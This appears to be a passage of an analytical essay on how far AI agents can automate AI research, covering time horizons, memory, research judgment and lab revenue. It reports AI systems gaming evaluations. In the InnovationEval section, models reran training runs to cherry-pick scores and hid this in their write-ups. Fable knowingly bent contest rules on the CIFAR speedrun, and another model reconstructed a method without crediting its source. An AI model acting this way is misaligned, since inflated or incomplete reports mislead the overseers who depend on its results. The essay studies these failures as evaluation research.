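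OpenAI's percentages make his reading plausible. Success falls only from 46% to 35% as tasks go from roughly three hours to roughly six. Hamilton's curve passes through both points if *k* is about 0.44, which gives a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours and an 80% horizon of about 10 minutes. This is a rough calculation from the middle of each range. The 80% horizon is so short because success depends only weakly on task length, so tasks have to be much shorter before the success rate rises to 80%.

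The kind of work seems to matter more. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. The rates for broader categories were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). An average horizon across all of these understates what a laboratory can delegate, because the laboratory can assign monitoring to agents and serving code to people.

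Several differences could reconcile Naam's figures with METR's, and the largest may be whose time is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. A task that counts as 16 minutes inside OpenAI could then count as 160 minutes on METR's scale, which would shrink the 33-fold gap to about threefold.

METR's tasks are also tidier than real ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom tight, and few tasks carry heavy penalties for mistakes. OpenAI's rates cover only work that agents finished without any intervention, so a task doesn't count if a researcher typed one helpful sentence. Both sets of figures are probably roughly right, but about different things. Naam's are the better guide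 to what agents can do alone on laboratories' actual work.

Naam also argues that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's trend would imply. But success on the four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled between March and October. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of that rise may come from changes in what researchers chose to delegate.

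Agents' short unaided horizons don't rule out a large effect on research. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times). According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the change. However, Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Anthropic also had METR redact some of the most important evidence. A doubled pace is still compatible with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, because researchers can correct agents partway, discard what fails, and give them the tasks that are easy to check.

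Checking still takes considerable effort. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that are laborious for people to correct. In such cases, *c* in the formula is closer to the expert's day than to the $1 test.

### Three senses of memory

Even an agent that seldom failed would have trouble with a months-long project if it forgot what it had learned. An agent's "memory" can mean three things. The context is the text a model can take into account at once, such as its instructions, the code it has just read and the results of its latest commands. Notes are files an agent leaves for later sessions or other agents. Lasting change is further training that alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Patel's complaint that models don't learn on the job is about lasting change.

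Today's models mostly rely on context and notes for memory. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, a book excerpt, compares them to consultants whom a client can hire only once each. Each consultant reads up on the previous ones' work, then does a limited amount more before a new one takes over.

During a six-month project to find a better way of choosing training data, an agent may have to fix a broken experiment. For that it needs the error message, the relevant code and perhaps the last few results, all of which fit in the context. But no session lasts six months, so the agent also needs notes on what the team tried and why it failed. Otherwise it could repeat an experiment that failed in the second month.

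Whether the project also needs lasting change in the agent depends on how much of a researcher's experience can be written down for others to use. Someone who joins in the fourth month can read the records and soon become useful, and research groups survive when members leave. This suggests that notes can convey a great deal of that experience. But the newcomer is already a trained researcher and keeps learning after reading the records, partly in ways that nobody writes down, whereas an agent with fixed weights would have only its notes.

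### Working around the lack of lasting memory

The simplest workaround is to summarise. When a session fills the context of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, the system condenses the history and continues. OpenAI calls this "compaction" and trained the model to work this way. OpenAI said the model had worked on single assignments for more than 24 hours in internal tests, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*.

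Summaries lose information, and the losses compound as errors do. If an important detail has a 95% chance of surviving each summary, it has a 36% chance of surviving 20 of them. Shared files are safer because the original record stays intact. But the agent still has to realise that an old result is relevant and look it up, whereas a human researcher who remembers a failed experiment can avoid repeating it without searching.

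Handing a project from one agent to the next might also raise the risk of failure. Another Effective Altruism Forum post, *on economics of a s i agents*, argues that if the failure rate falls as an agent works, each new agent starts again at the high initial rate. Splitting a long plan among several agents would then be worse than letting one agent retry. This is a concern if agents become more dependable as they get to know a project. But if the failure rate falls only because impossible tasks fail early, a new agent with good notes needn't be at a disadvantage.

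Laboratories could also retrain their models often on records of their own work. Kokotajlo replies to Patel that gradual retraining of this kind may be enough, even if no model ever learns on the job as a person does. Thousands of copies would work on different projects, and the laboratory would record what they did and how it turned out. The next version could then learn from all of these records, which would cover more work than an employee does in one career.

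Retraining works best for lessons that come up often. If agents launch training runs thousands of times a month, their records contain many examples of each common mistake, and training on those records can make the mistakes rarer. A lesson that came up once, in one project, gives the next version of the model almost nothing to learn from, though it may be what that project needs. New training can also damage a model's existing abilities, so each version needs testing. Agents also have to wait for each new version. With monthly retraining, a six-month project would get about five updates, whereas a person can avoid a mistake the day after spotting it.

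OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November. At that rate, about three new models would come out during a six-month project. But new models can improve for many reasons besides training on a company's records, and the rise in OpenAI's success rates doesn't show that its agents remember more about the projects they work on.

The other evidence from 2025 and 2026 also suggests more progress in working around the problem than in solving it. Compaction made sessions longer, but the model didn't learn from them. Agents became more reliable, but *k* stayed near 0.6. *On economics of a s i agents* treats a low *k* as a sign of the ability to learn during a task, which would mean the gap between agents and people hasn't closed. This interpretation is speculative because *k* also depends on which tasks METR chose. *Agent economics a botec on feasibility* regards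 a breakthrough in continual learning as essential for agents with general human abilities, and mentions forecasts that put it 5 to 20 years away. In Kokotajlo's view, AI can do most research work without such a breakthrough if the work is repetitive enough for periodic training to pick up what matters.

If he is right, laboratories would benefit before their customers. A laboratory owns both the model and the records of its researchers' work, so it can train the model on those records. An accounting firm that rents the same model usually can't change its weights, and its clients may not want their files used for training. The firm's agents could keep forgetting each client's habits for years while the laboratory's agents learned the routines of AI research, so the firm's complaints about forgetful agents would be weak evidence about the laboratory's agents.

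## Research judgment

Retraining on a laboratory's records may teach agents the routines of AI research, but researchers also need judgment. Even Anthropic thinks agents fall well short there. In *When AI builds itself*, it says people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. Most of this judgment, which people in the field often call taste, can be split into separate abilities and tested.

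Before a team looks for a better way to choose training data, someone has to choose that question over others that would use the same chips. The team then has to design an experiment large enough to distinguish a real improvement from random variation between training runs. If the new method helps with mathematics but hurts coding, the team has to work out whether either effect is real. If the method keeps failing, they have to drop it, without giving up too early. Finally, they have to decide whether the evidence is good enough to change how the company trains its next model.

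Existing tests show little about how well agents choose research questions, because nearly all of them supply the question. They show more about the other four abilities, especially when the work has no score to optimise. A score removes much of the need for judgment. If the aim is to make a program faster, for example, the experiment is to time it, the result is one number, and a change that doesn't improve that number has failed.

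### Work with a score

Agents have become much better at scored work. In the test Clark cites, Anthropic's models speed up code that trains a small AI model, and the code must still pass a fixed set of correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic considers Claude superhuman at this kind of work. But the starting code must have left a lot of room for improvement to make a 52-fold speedup possible.

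Agents have also done well when they had a score but no set method. In another Anthropic project, they looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the performance of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

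Such successes may not be typical. METR (2026) warns that reports of AI's contributions to research favour successes, and that the contributions are hard to compare with human effort. To see whether discovery had sped up overall, METR collected historical records for seven long-running optimisation problems, including the speed of training small models, the strength of a chess program and the compression of text (*How much has discovery accelerated?*, 2026). It found no clear acceleration by August. Solutions to the open problems listed by the mathematician Paul Erdős seemed to be arriving faster, but METR had no reliable baseline.

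### The apple-picking model

Why might agents make striking gains on a problem without permanently speeding up progress on it? Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggest an answer that takes the metaphor of low-hanging fruit literally. The possible improvements to an algorithm are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them but pick slowly, while agents pick quickly but can reach only a share *λ* of them. Let *H* be spending on people multiplied by the rate at which they find apples, and let *A* be the same for agents. The share of apples left on the tree is then

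*λ* × e^(−*H* − *A*) + (1 − *λ*) × e^(−*H*)

The first term covers the low apples, which both agents and people can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick. For illustration, suppose that agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them ten times as fast as people do for the same money. One unit of spending then adds either 1 to *A* or 0.1 to *H*.

| Units spent | Apples picked by agents alone | Apples picked by people alone |
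|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 35% | 18% |
| 5 | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |
| 20 | 40% | 86% |

With these numbers, a laboratory should spend its first 1.8 units on agents and everything after that on people. By the time it switches, the agents have picked a third of the apples, which would have taken people about four units. People then pick the same proportion of the remaining apples per unit as they would have without agents. The agents therefore move progress forward once without making it permanently faster.

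The apple-picking model differs from the economic models behind the core feedback loop, in which better AI raises the rate of progress for as long as people use it. Instead, each new generation of agents can reach a little higher, which brings another jump in progress. Progress becomes self-sustaining only if each doubling of the agents' time horizon lets them find enough improvements to more than double the time horizon of the next generation. Whether that happens depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach.

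Cunningham and Shetty give loose estimates of the current jump, which as of March 2026 they put at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. Running the same agent again would not add a second week or month, because it has already made the improvements it can find. A time horizon measured on code that only people have optimised can therefore make an agent look more useful than it would be on code that other agents have already optimised.

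The history of the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest METR used to test its expenditure horizon, fits the model reasonably well. One of the largest human contributions was Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights during training, which cut training time by 21% and has since been used to train much larger models. One AI system's contribution cut training time by about 1.2% by replacing slow loops with library calls, and another cut it by about 0.9% by combining two operations on the chip. In tests on the speedrun, the AI company Prime Intellect found that agents' successful changes were mostly adjustments to the training procedure, such as keeping the learning rate high for longer.

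Newer models can find harder improvements, as the apple-picking model predicts. The forum post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record in a contest to train an image classifier quickly. Anthropic's Fable cut the time from 1.98 seconds to 1.828 with a new downsampling technique. But it broke the spirit of the rules in several of its attempts, sometimes knowingly, and people had to regrade much of its work.

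Cunningham and Shetty leave out some important effects. Agents help people make discoveries faster as well as making their own, and a human discovery can make new ones possible for agents. Both effects would make progress smoother and faster than the simple model predicts.

### Two unpublished papers

Tests without an automatic score are much rarer, because somebody has to read the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent had to answer each question and write a paper. One of the original paper's authors, who knew the question unusually well, then graded it as a conference reviewer would.

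One question was whether researchers could measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that would go off when a model of tabular data became less accurate because new data differed from the old. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, separate credits for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors had helped set these budgets at a level they thought sufficient.

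The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, even though the agents could handle the engineering. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired a group of rented machines that kept crashing. Before the study, nine of eleven collaborators had wrongly predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix.

The agents' first hypotheses were good too, and both reviewers said they resembled their own early approaches. But the agents chose experiments that tested those ideas poorly. They relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data, so a failed experiment showed little about whether an idea was sound. In the personality study, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait partly by counting words from a list of typical words. The reviewer pointed out that this could be circular.

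The agent building the alarm abandoned six approaches within fourteen hours. It then argued that no alarm based on the model's internal workings could do better than existing methods, and held to that conclusion for the remaining 100-plus hours. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but he objected to the "huge leap" from a few failed signals to the claim that none could succeed. The agent had read its individual results correctly but badly misjudged how much they proved.

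The other agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it tested only one, saw some promising results, and stopped exploring after five hours. So the agents gave up ambitious ideas too early and then held on to weak ones too long. Both errors could come from treating a small experiment as decisive.

Criticism did not get the agents back on course either. Each agent could ask a second agent to review its draft, and across many rounds that reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient of the other automatic reviewers.

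The agents also stopped with most of their money unspent. According to R&D World, the two runs used $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the work again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have little sense of how much they can do in an hour, because they learned from the writing of people, who work far more slowly.

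To check whether the model or its software had caused the failures, the team gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding software. The model made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It did find a real dataset for its tests, but otherwise failed in much the same ways. *InnovatorBench*, which tested research agents built on older models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, also reported impatience and poor resource management.

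Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit something, which may have pushed one of them to write up a negative result. Members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. More importantly, nobody gave a human researcher six days on the same questions. The original authors had worked for months, and most people would probably also fail to write an acceptable conference paper in a week. The scores therefore don't show that agents have worse judgment than people. The logs are better evidence of poor judgment, because a competent researcher whose draft had just failed another review probably wouldn't stop with hours and most of the budget left.

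### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a method as good as one people have already found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports its first results. The method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each (hours of running time on a single AI chip) to develop a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO, and neither had internet access.

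Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it slowed training. Over the same training time, it achieved only 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported gains. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and kept the better results. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

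Picking the best of many runs can produce a large apparent gain by chance. If scores from identical runs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 20 runs will on average be about 0.9 points above the mean. A laboratory that saw only the best run could adopt a useless method.

Sol had behaved better in the test by Kirgis and colleagues, where it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result, possibly because they asked for a paper while Epoch AI gave it a number to beat. With so few runs this is only a guess, but if it is right, adding a score can make agents' results less trustworthy as well as making the task easier.

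Two models also failed to match the SDPO paper's result despite apparently knowing its method. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the paper in training, got the highest score by partly reconstructing the method without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments. This resembles the early abandonment in the conference papers, except that here the idea was known to work.

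InnovationEval has so far covered only one human method, which Epoch AI chose after it had succeeded. Many research teams given 3,000 GPU-hours would also fail to produce something as good as SDPO, so 15% doesn't measure how agents compare with a typical researcher. Fable 5's result is especially hard to interpret because, as Kirgis and colleagues note, Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. The version without those limits might do better, and it would be more relevant to a forecast about laboratories.

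### Signs that judgment is improving

Owen and Bye say progress has been exceptionally fast, with recent models scoring far better than models from a year earlier would have. Anthropic has tried to measure that progress on individual decisions. In its researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026, it found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

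Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 8 or 9 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The comparison doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic chose moments when the human decision had room for improvement, and a model choosing at random among sensible steps might also have beaten many of those decisions. Claude may also favour suggestions that resemble its own. The change in results from one model to the next is more informative than any single result, since every model was tested on the same moments.

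Even if agents have become better at choosing the next step in an investigation, that is only part of judgment. Researchers also have to recognise when the whole investigation should stop. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents often made sensible small corrections but never reconsidered their projects. A researcher whose agent won every one of Anthropic's comparisons might still have to decide when to start again.

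Agents have improved at interpreting confusing evidence when they can test their explanations quickly. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the system and little else. In about two hours, Claude tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days. An investigation like that needs judgment at every step, but each wrong guess wastes only minutes, and the crashes stop when the answer is right.

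### Whether many cheap experiments can replace judgment

An agent with poor judgment could still make discoveries by trying everything. Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* project, which Cunningham and Shetty describe, comes close to this. Over about two days, an agent tried some 700 changes to the code for training a small language model and found about 20 that helped. Together, these changes cut the time needed to reach a standard level of performance by around 11%. The 3% success rate hardly mattered because each attempt took only about five minutes on one chip.

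It would matter a great deal if each attempt required a $10,000 training run, because the 20 improvements would then cost $7 million. Judgment, like reliability, matters most when trials are expensive. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect agents to do better at refining the instructions and software around a finished model than at pretraining, where it is expensive to test whether a change works at full scale.

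Running more trials at once helps less when each trial depends on the result of the last. A laboratory can test 700 independent settings in parallel, but it can't choose how to follow up on a surprising result until it has seen that result. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes a similar point about research in general. It argues that forecasts need to consider how much effort a field can use at one time, as well as how much is available.

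More money may not help much either. In *Expenditure on Agents*, Cunningham (2026) argues that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. If so, a laboratory that spent ten times as much on agents would solve few problems that its agents could not solve already. Kirgis and colleagues' results are consistent with this. One model left most of its budget unused, another spent everything, and neither produced good research.

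Better automatic reviewers could change this. If an AI reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, a laboratory could produce a thousand weak papers, keep the best one, and train its agents to write more like it. Kirgis and colleagues think the gap between what their agents wrote and what the automatic reviewers could criticise might make this possible. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The study therefore can't show whether any AI reviewer can reliably tell good research from bad.

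Like Clark, Anthropic argues that AI could keep accelerating research even if it never acquired good taste. It supposes that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work and that Claude can handle the rest. If the share were 5%, then by Amdahl's law research could go up to 20 times faster with people still setting all of the direction. But Anthropic is treating judgment as a separate task that comes before the others. In the two conference projects, people had already set the direction, and the agents failed later, when they chose data, interpreted results and decided whether to continue. If people have to supply judgment throughout a project, their share of the work is much larger than 5% and the limit is lower. At 25%, for example, research could go at most four times faster.

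### The same failing in ordinary firms

Some of these weaknesses also appear in office work. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* forgot constraints and skipped checks. Similarly, the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues exceeded the conference's nine-page limit and ignored instructions they had acknowledged at the start about how long to explore. Agents in the Remote Labor Index overrated their finished work, much as the research agents trusted a lenient reviewer too much. Knowing when work is good enough therefore seems to be a general problem, and if a firm rejects agents for handing in unfinished accounts, the same weakness matters in research.

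Failing to learn from practice may be another shared weakness. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI experiment in which three leading models did not improve at a complex board game after 30 attempts, even though they could keep notes. Patel made a similar complaint about tidying transcripts.

Other parts of research judgment matter less in most firms. A payroll department, for example, rarely has to design a decisive experiment or abandon a theory. Several of the same researchers had earlier used a similar set-up, with the older Claude Opus 4.6, to build and release an iPhone app without human help. Building an app takes a lot of engineering but no scientific discovery, so agents could become common in software firms while remaining poor researchers. Payroll departments, meanwhile, might adopt agents slowly because of old systems or liability, not because the agents have weak judgment.

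The same weakness in an agent can do more damage in a firm than in an AI laboratory. Some firms need more reliability, and some also lack the expertise to catch an agent's mistakes. A small business, for example, may hire an accountant because nobody there can tell good accounts from bad ones. An AI researcher, by contrast, can read an agent's draft, see that it rests on too little data and send it back with better instructions.

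## Whether agent sales pay for the computing power

While the feedback loop in automated AI research is too weak to sustain itself, someone has to pay for more staff and chips every year. If that money comes from agent sales, broader adoption can change timelines.

When people and firms buy more AI, the laboratory that sells it pays for computing power with the revenue, or with money from investors who expect revenue to grow. It uses the computing power for training and experiments. Better models then attract more customers, and the cycle repeats.

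### From a sale to a better model

Revenue can rise within weeks of a better model's release, because many customers pay for what they use. Firms that first need practice with agents take some months longer to increase their spending. Companies often report revenue as a run rate, which scales up a recent month or quarter to a full year. Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

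Only part of that revenue is available for research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the costs of serving customers, partners' fees and marketing. A year earlier it kept 2 cents, so sales then paid for almost no research.

Turning money into chips is the slowest step. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and it expects some of the chips it has arranged to arrive only between 2028 and 2031. A laboratory can rent chips at short notice, but they cost more. When Anthropic did this on a large scale, its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

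Training the next model then takes some more months. In total, getting from a sale to a better model takes roughly two years if the laboratory orders chips in the ordinary way, and perhaps one year if it rents them. Investors can shorten the wait by paying in advance. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that Anthropic has to book much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows how much customers will use. The supply of chips for training this year's models therefore depends on how much uptake people expected a year or two ago.

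More computing power means more research only if customers don't use it all. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a response to *AI 2027*, argues that if a little more research computing could bring extremely rapid progress, laboratories would give serving customers much lower priority. It expects research's share of computing to fall, but at Anthropic that share has risen. Serving paying customers took at most 44% of the computing bill in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later, while at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. This is weak evidence for rapid progress, though, because Anthropic also became much more efficient at serving customers.

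### The sums involved

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because Anthropic filed them with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public in November. OpenAI's accounts are still private, and one widely reported figure was wrong. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) relayed a September report that annualized revenue was near $70 billion, but Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) puts it at about $50 billion. OpenAI had told investors that its revenue had grown by 70%, and they applied that growth to the $40 billion reported in August. The 70% was growth since the start of July, which implies that annualized revenue was about $29 billion at that time.

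| Figure | Amount | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's run rate, 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | Company filing |
| OpenAI's run rate, September 2026 | About $50 billion | Press reports from unnamed sources |
| OpenAI's run rate, end of 2026 | $70 billion | Company projection, reported by an unnamed source |
| OpenAI's total spending through 2030 | About $600 billion | Target reported in early 2026 |
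| Capital spending in 2026 by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $720–740 billion | Companies' guidance, October 2026 |

The two run rates may not be comparable, because the companies may calculate them differently. OpenAI's year-end projection comes from The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), and its spending target comes from The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge*.

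The $600 billion is planned spending, and OpenAI's cash burn will be the part that revenue doesn't cover, which depends heavily on uptake. If the annual revenue run rate reaches $70 billion at the end of 2026 and then stops growing, OpenAI would take in about $320 billion from the start of 2026 to the end of 2030 and would need $280 billion from other sources. If revenue instead grew by 40% a year after 2026, sales would cover the full $600 billion.

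*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the capital spending figure at over $640 billion in January. Much of this builds data centres that laboratories rent, but some supports the four companies' own search engines, advertising and other products. Plans for 2027 are larger. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for the largest data-centre operators.

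### Heavy use by a few customers

Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than the number of firms that use AI. Its revenue in the year to September 2026 was about 13 times the previous year's, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The share of American businesses using AI rose by less than 50% between November 2025 and early October 2026, according to Census Bureau surveys.

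Most of Anthropic's growth seems to have come from existing customers. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, so customers who as a group spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900. If that figure covers the same customers and period as the 13-fold rise, existing customers account for about two-thirds of the added revenue.

About 11,900 Anthropic customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September. More than 1,900 of them spent at least $1 million, and about 250 spent at least $10 million. These minimums add up to only about $5 billion of Anthropic's roughly $35 billion in revenue over that year, so the counts don't show exactly how concentrated its sales are. But 11,900 customers is very few compared with the millions of businesses in the United States alone.

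Coding is a large part of what these customers buy. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) attributes much of Anthropic's growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, and The Paypers names Claude Code in particular. Strong demand for coding software also helped push OpenAI's annualised revenue past $40 billion in August, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026). Subscriptions and advertising contributed too, so OpenAI's revenue probably depends less on coding than Anthropic's does. OpenAI earns less than Anthropic despite having over a billion weekly users.

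If outside programmers used agents as heavily as the median OpenAI researcher, at about $150,000 a year each, 540,000 of them would generate all of Anthropic's $81 billion in revenue. That is less than a third of the software engineers in the United States. Anthropic could then earn the same revenue even if accountants, shops and hospitals didn't use agents.

Some revenue may come from distillation rather than ordinary use. In distillation, other AI developers pay for a model's outputs and train their own systems on them. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that Anthropic has been trying to limit this, and that its effect on revenue is unknown.

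The laboratories need revenue, and so far a narrow group of heavy users has supplied enough of it for very fast growth without broad adoption. But that group can't keep increasing its spending ninefold every year, so further growth will eventually have to come from other kinds of work.

### The condition with money included

Cunningham and colleagues add this route to the core feedback loop in a longer condition for self-sustaining acceleration. It uses these elasticities:

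- *y* is the response of economic output to AI capability.
- *t* and *d* are the responses of capability to training computing power and to data.
- *a* is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency.
- *x* and *i* are the responses of algorithmic discovery to computing power for experiments and for running AI researchers.
- *s* is the response of algorithmic discovery to the efficiency of existing algorithms.

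If *core* is the strength of the core feedback loop, acceleration sustains itself when

*core* + *y* × (*t* + *d*) + *a* × *y* × (*x* + *i*)/(1 − *s*) > 1

The second term covers output that pays for training and data, which improve AI directly. The third covers output that pays for experiments and AI researchers, which improve AI through better algorithms. Output can mean a country's GDP or one lab's revenue. Chips bought with that output now count as part of the loop, so "self-sustaining" no longer means the supply of chips stays constant.

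The condition assumes that spending on computing power and data rises by 1% for every 1% rise in output, and that the second term is below 1. If that term were above 1, sales and training alone would produce an acceleration, even if AI contributed nothing to research.

Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated this condition. The following figures are not theirs, and they are only an illustration. The AI Futures Project has observed revenue rising about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. Taking revenue as output, *y* is then ln(10)/15, or about 0.15. Multiplying by the 6.5 that Cunningham and colleagues use for the response of capability to training computing power gives

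ln(10)/15 × 6.5 ≈ 1.0

On these numbers, the training loop is at the threshold by itself. The table adds the core loop for two cases in which revenue grows more slowly, using both the 0.59 from Anthropic's survey of its engineers and the 0.37 derived from Kwa's lower estimate of their gains.

| Revenue growth over 15 ECI points | Training loop | With a core loop of 0.59 | With a core loop of 0.37 |
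|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.0 | At the threshold without it | At the threshold without it |
| 3.2 times | 0.50 | 1.09 | 0.87 |
| 1.8 times | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Recent growth falls near the first two rows. Anthropic's models take a little over a year to gain 15 points, and the company's first-half revenue rose 14-fold in a year. OpenAI's revenue run rate went from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 to about $50 billion in September, equivalent to tripling each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar rate for AI companies in general and treat Anthropic as an outlier.

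But revenue and capability can rise together without either causing all of the other's growth. Laboratories also hired sales staff, cut prices and built products around their models. Anthropic may have won some of its customers from rivals, in which case its growth adds less to the industry's spending on chips than to its own. Investment can also raise both revenue and capability by paying for a better model and its marketing.

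Spending on computing power has not risen in proportion to revenue either. Anthropic's first-half revenue rose 14-fold, while its computing bill rose only 3.8-fold. If that pattern held, a tenfold rise in revenue would come with a 3.2-fold rise in computing spending, which would halve the training loop and move Anthropic from the first row of the table to the second. The link between revenue and computing spending is probably stronger than this, because Anthropic ordered much of its 2026 capacity before it saw its 2026 revenue. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion to $265.6 billion in the first half of the year, and the bill does not yet include those chips.

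The supply of chips and electricity also limits how much computing power extra revenue can buy. Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its supply of computing power. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026. When supply is short, some of the extra revenue goes to higher prices.

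On the other hand, the calculation leaves out data from use and the entire third term, which lowers its totals. If computing power accounts for the two-thirds of development costs that don't go on researchers' salaries, and shares of spending again equal elasticities, the third term is about two-thirds as large as the training loop. Including it adds 0.33 to the second row and 0.17 to the third, which raises even the 0.84 to about 1.

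So the illustration can't show whether AI progress has passed the threshold, but it does suggest that the loop through customers' money could be about as strong as the core loop. That makes it hard to leave uptake out of a forecast. The loop through customers' money is much slower, though, because researchers can use a better coding agent the day it is ready, while money from its sales may take two years to lead to a better model.

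### Whether investors can take the customers' place

Supporters of the laboratory argument can object that customers don't pay for most of this computing power. Cunningham and colleagues themselves say that laboratories' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. If investors will pay for the chips anyway, slow adoption of agents need not delay automated AI research.

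The objection was clearly right about Anthropic in early 2025, when its computing costs were 201% of its revenue. By the first half of 2026 they had fallen to 55% of revenue, and customers were paying for most of its computing. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* points out that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

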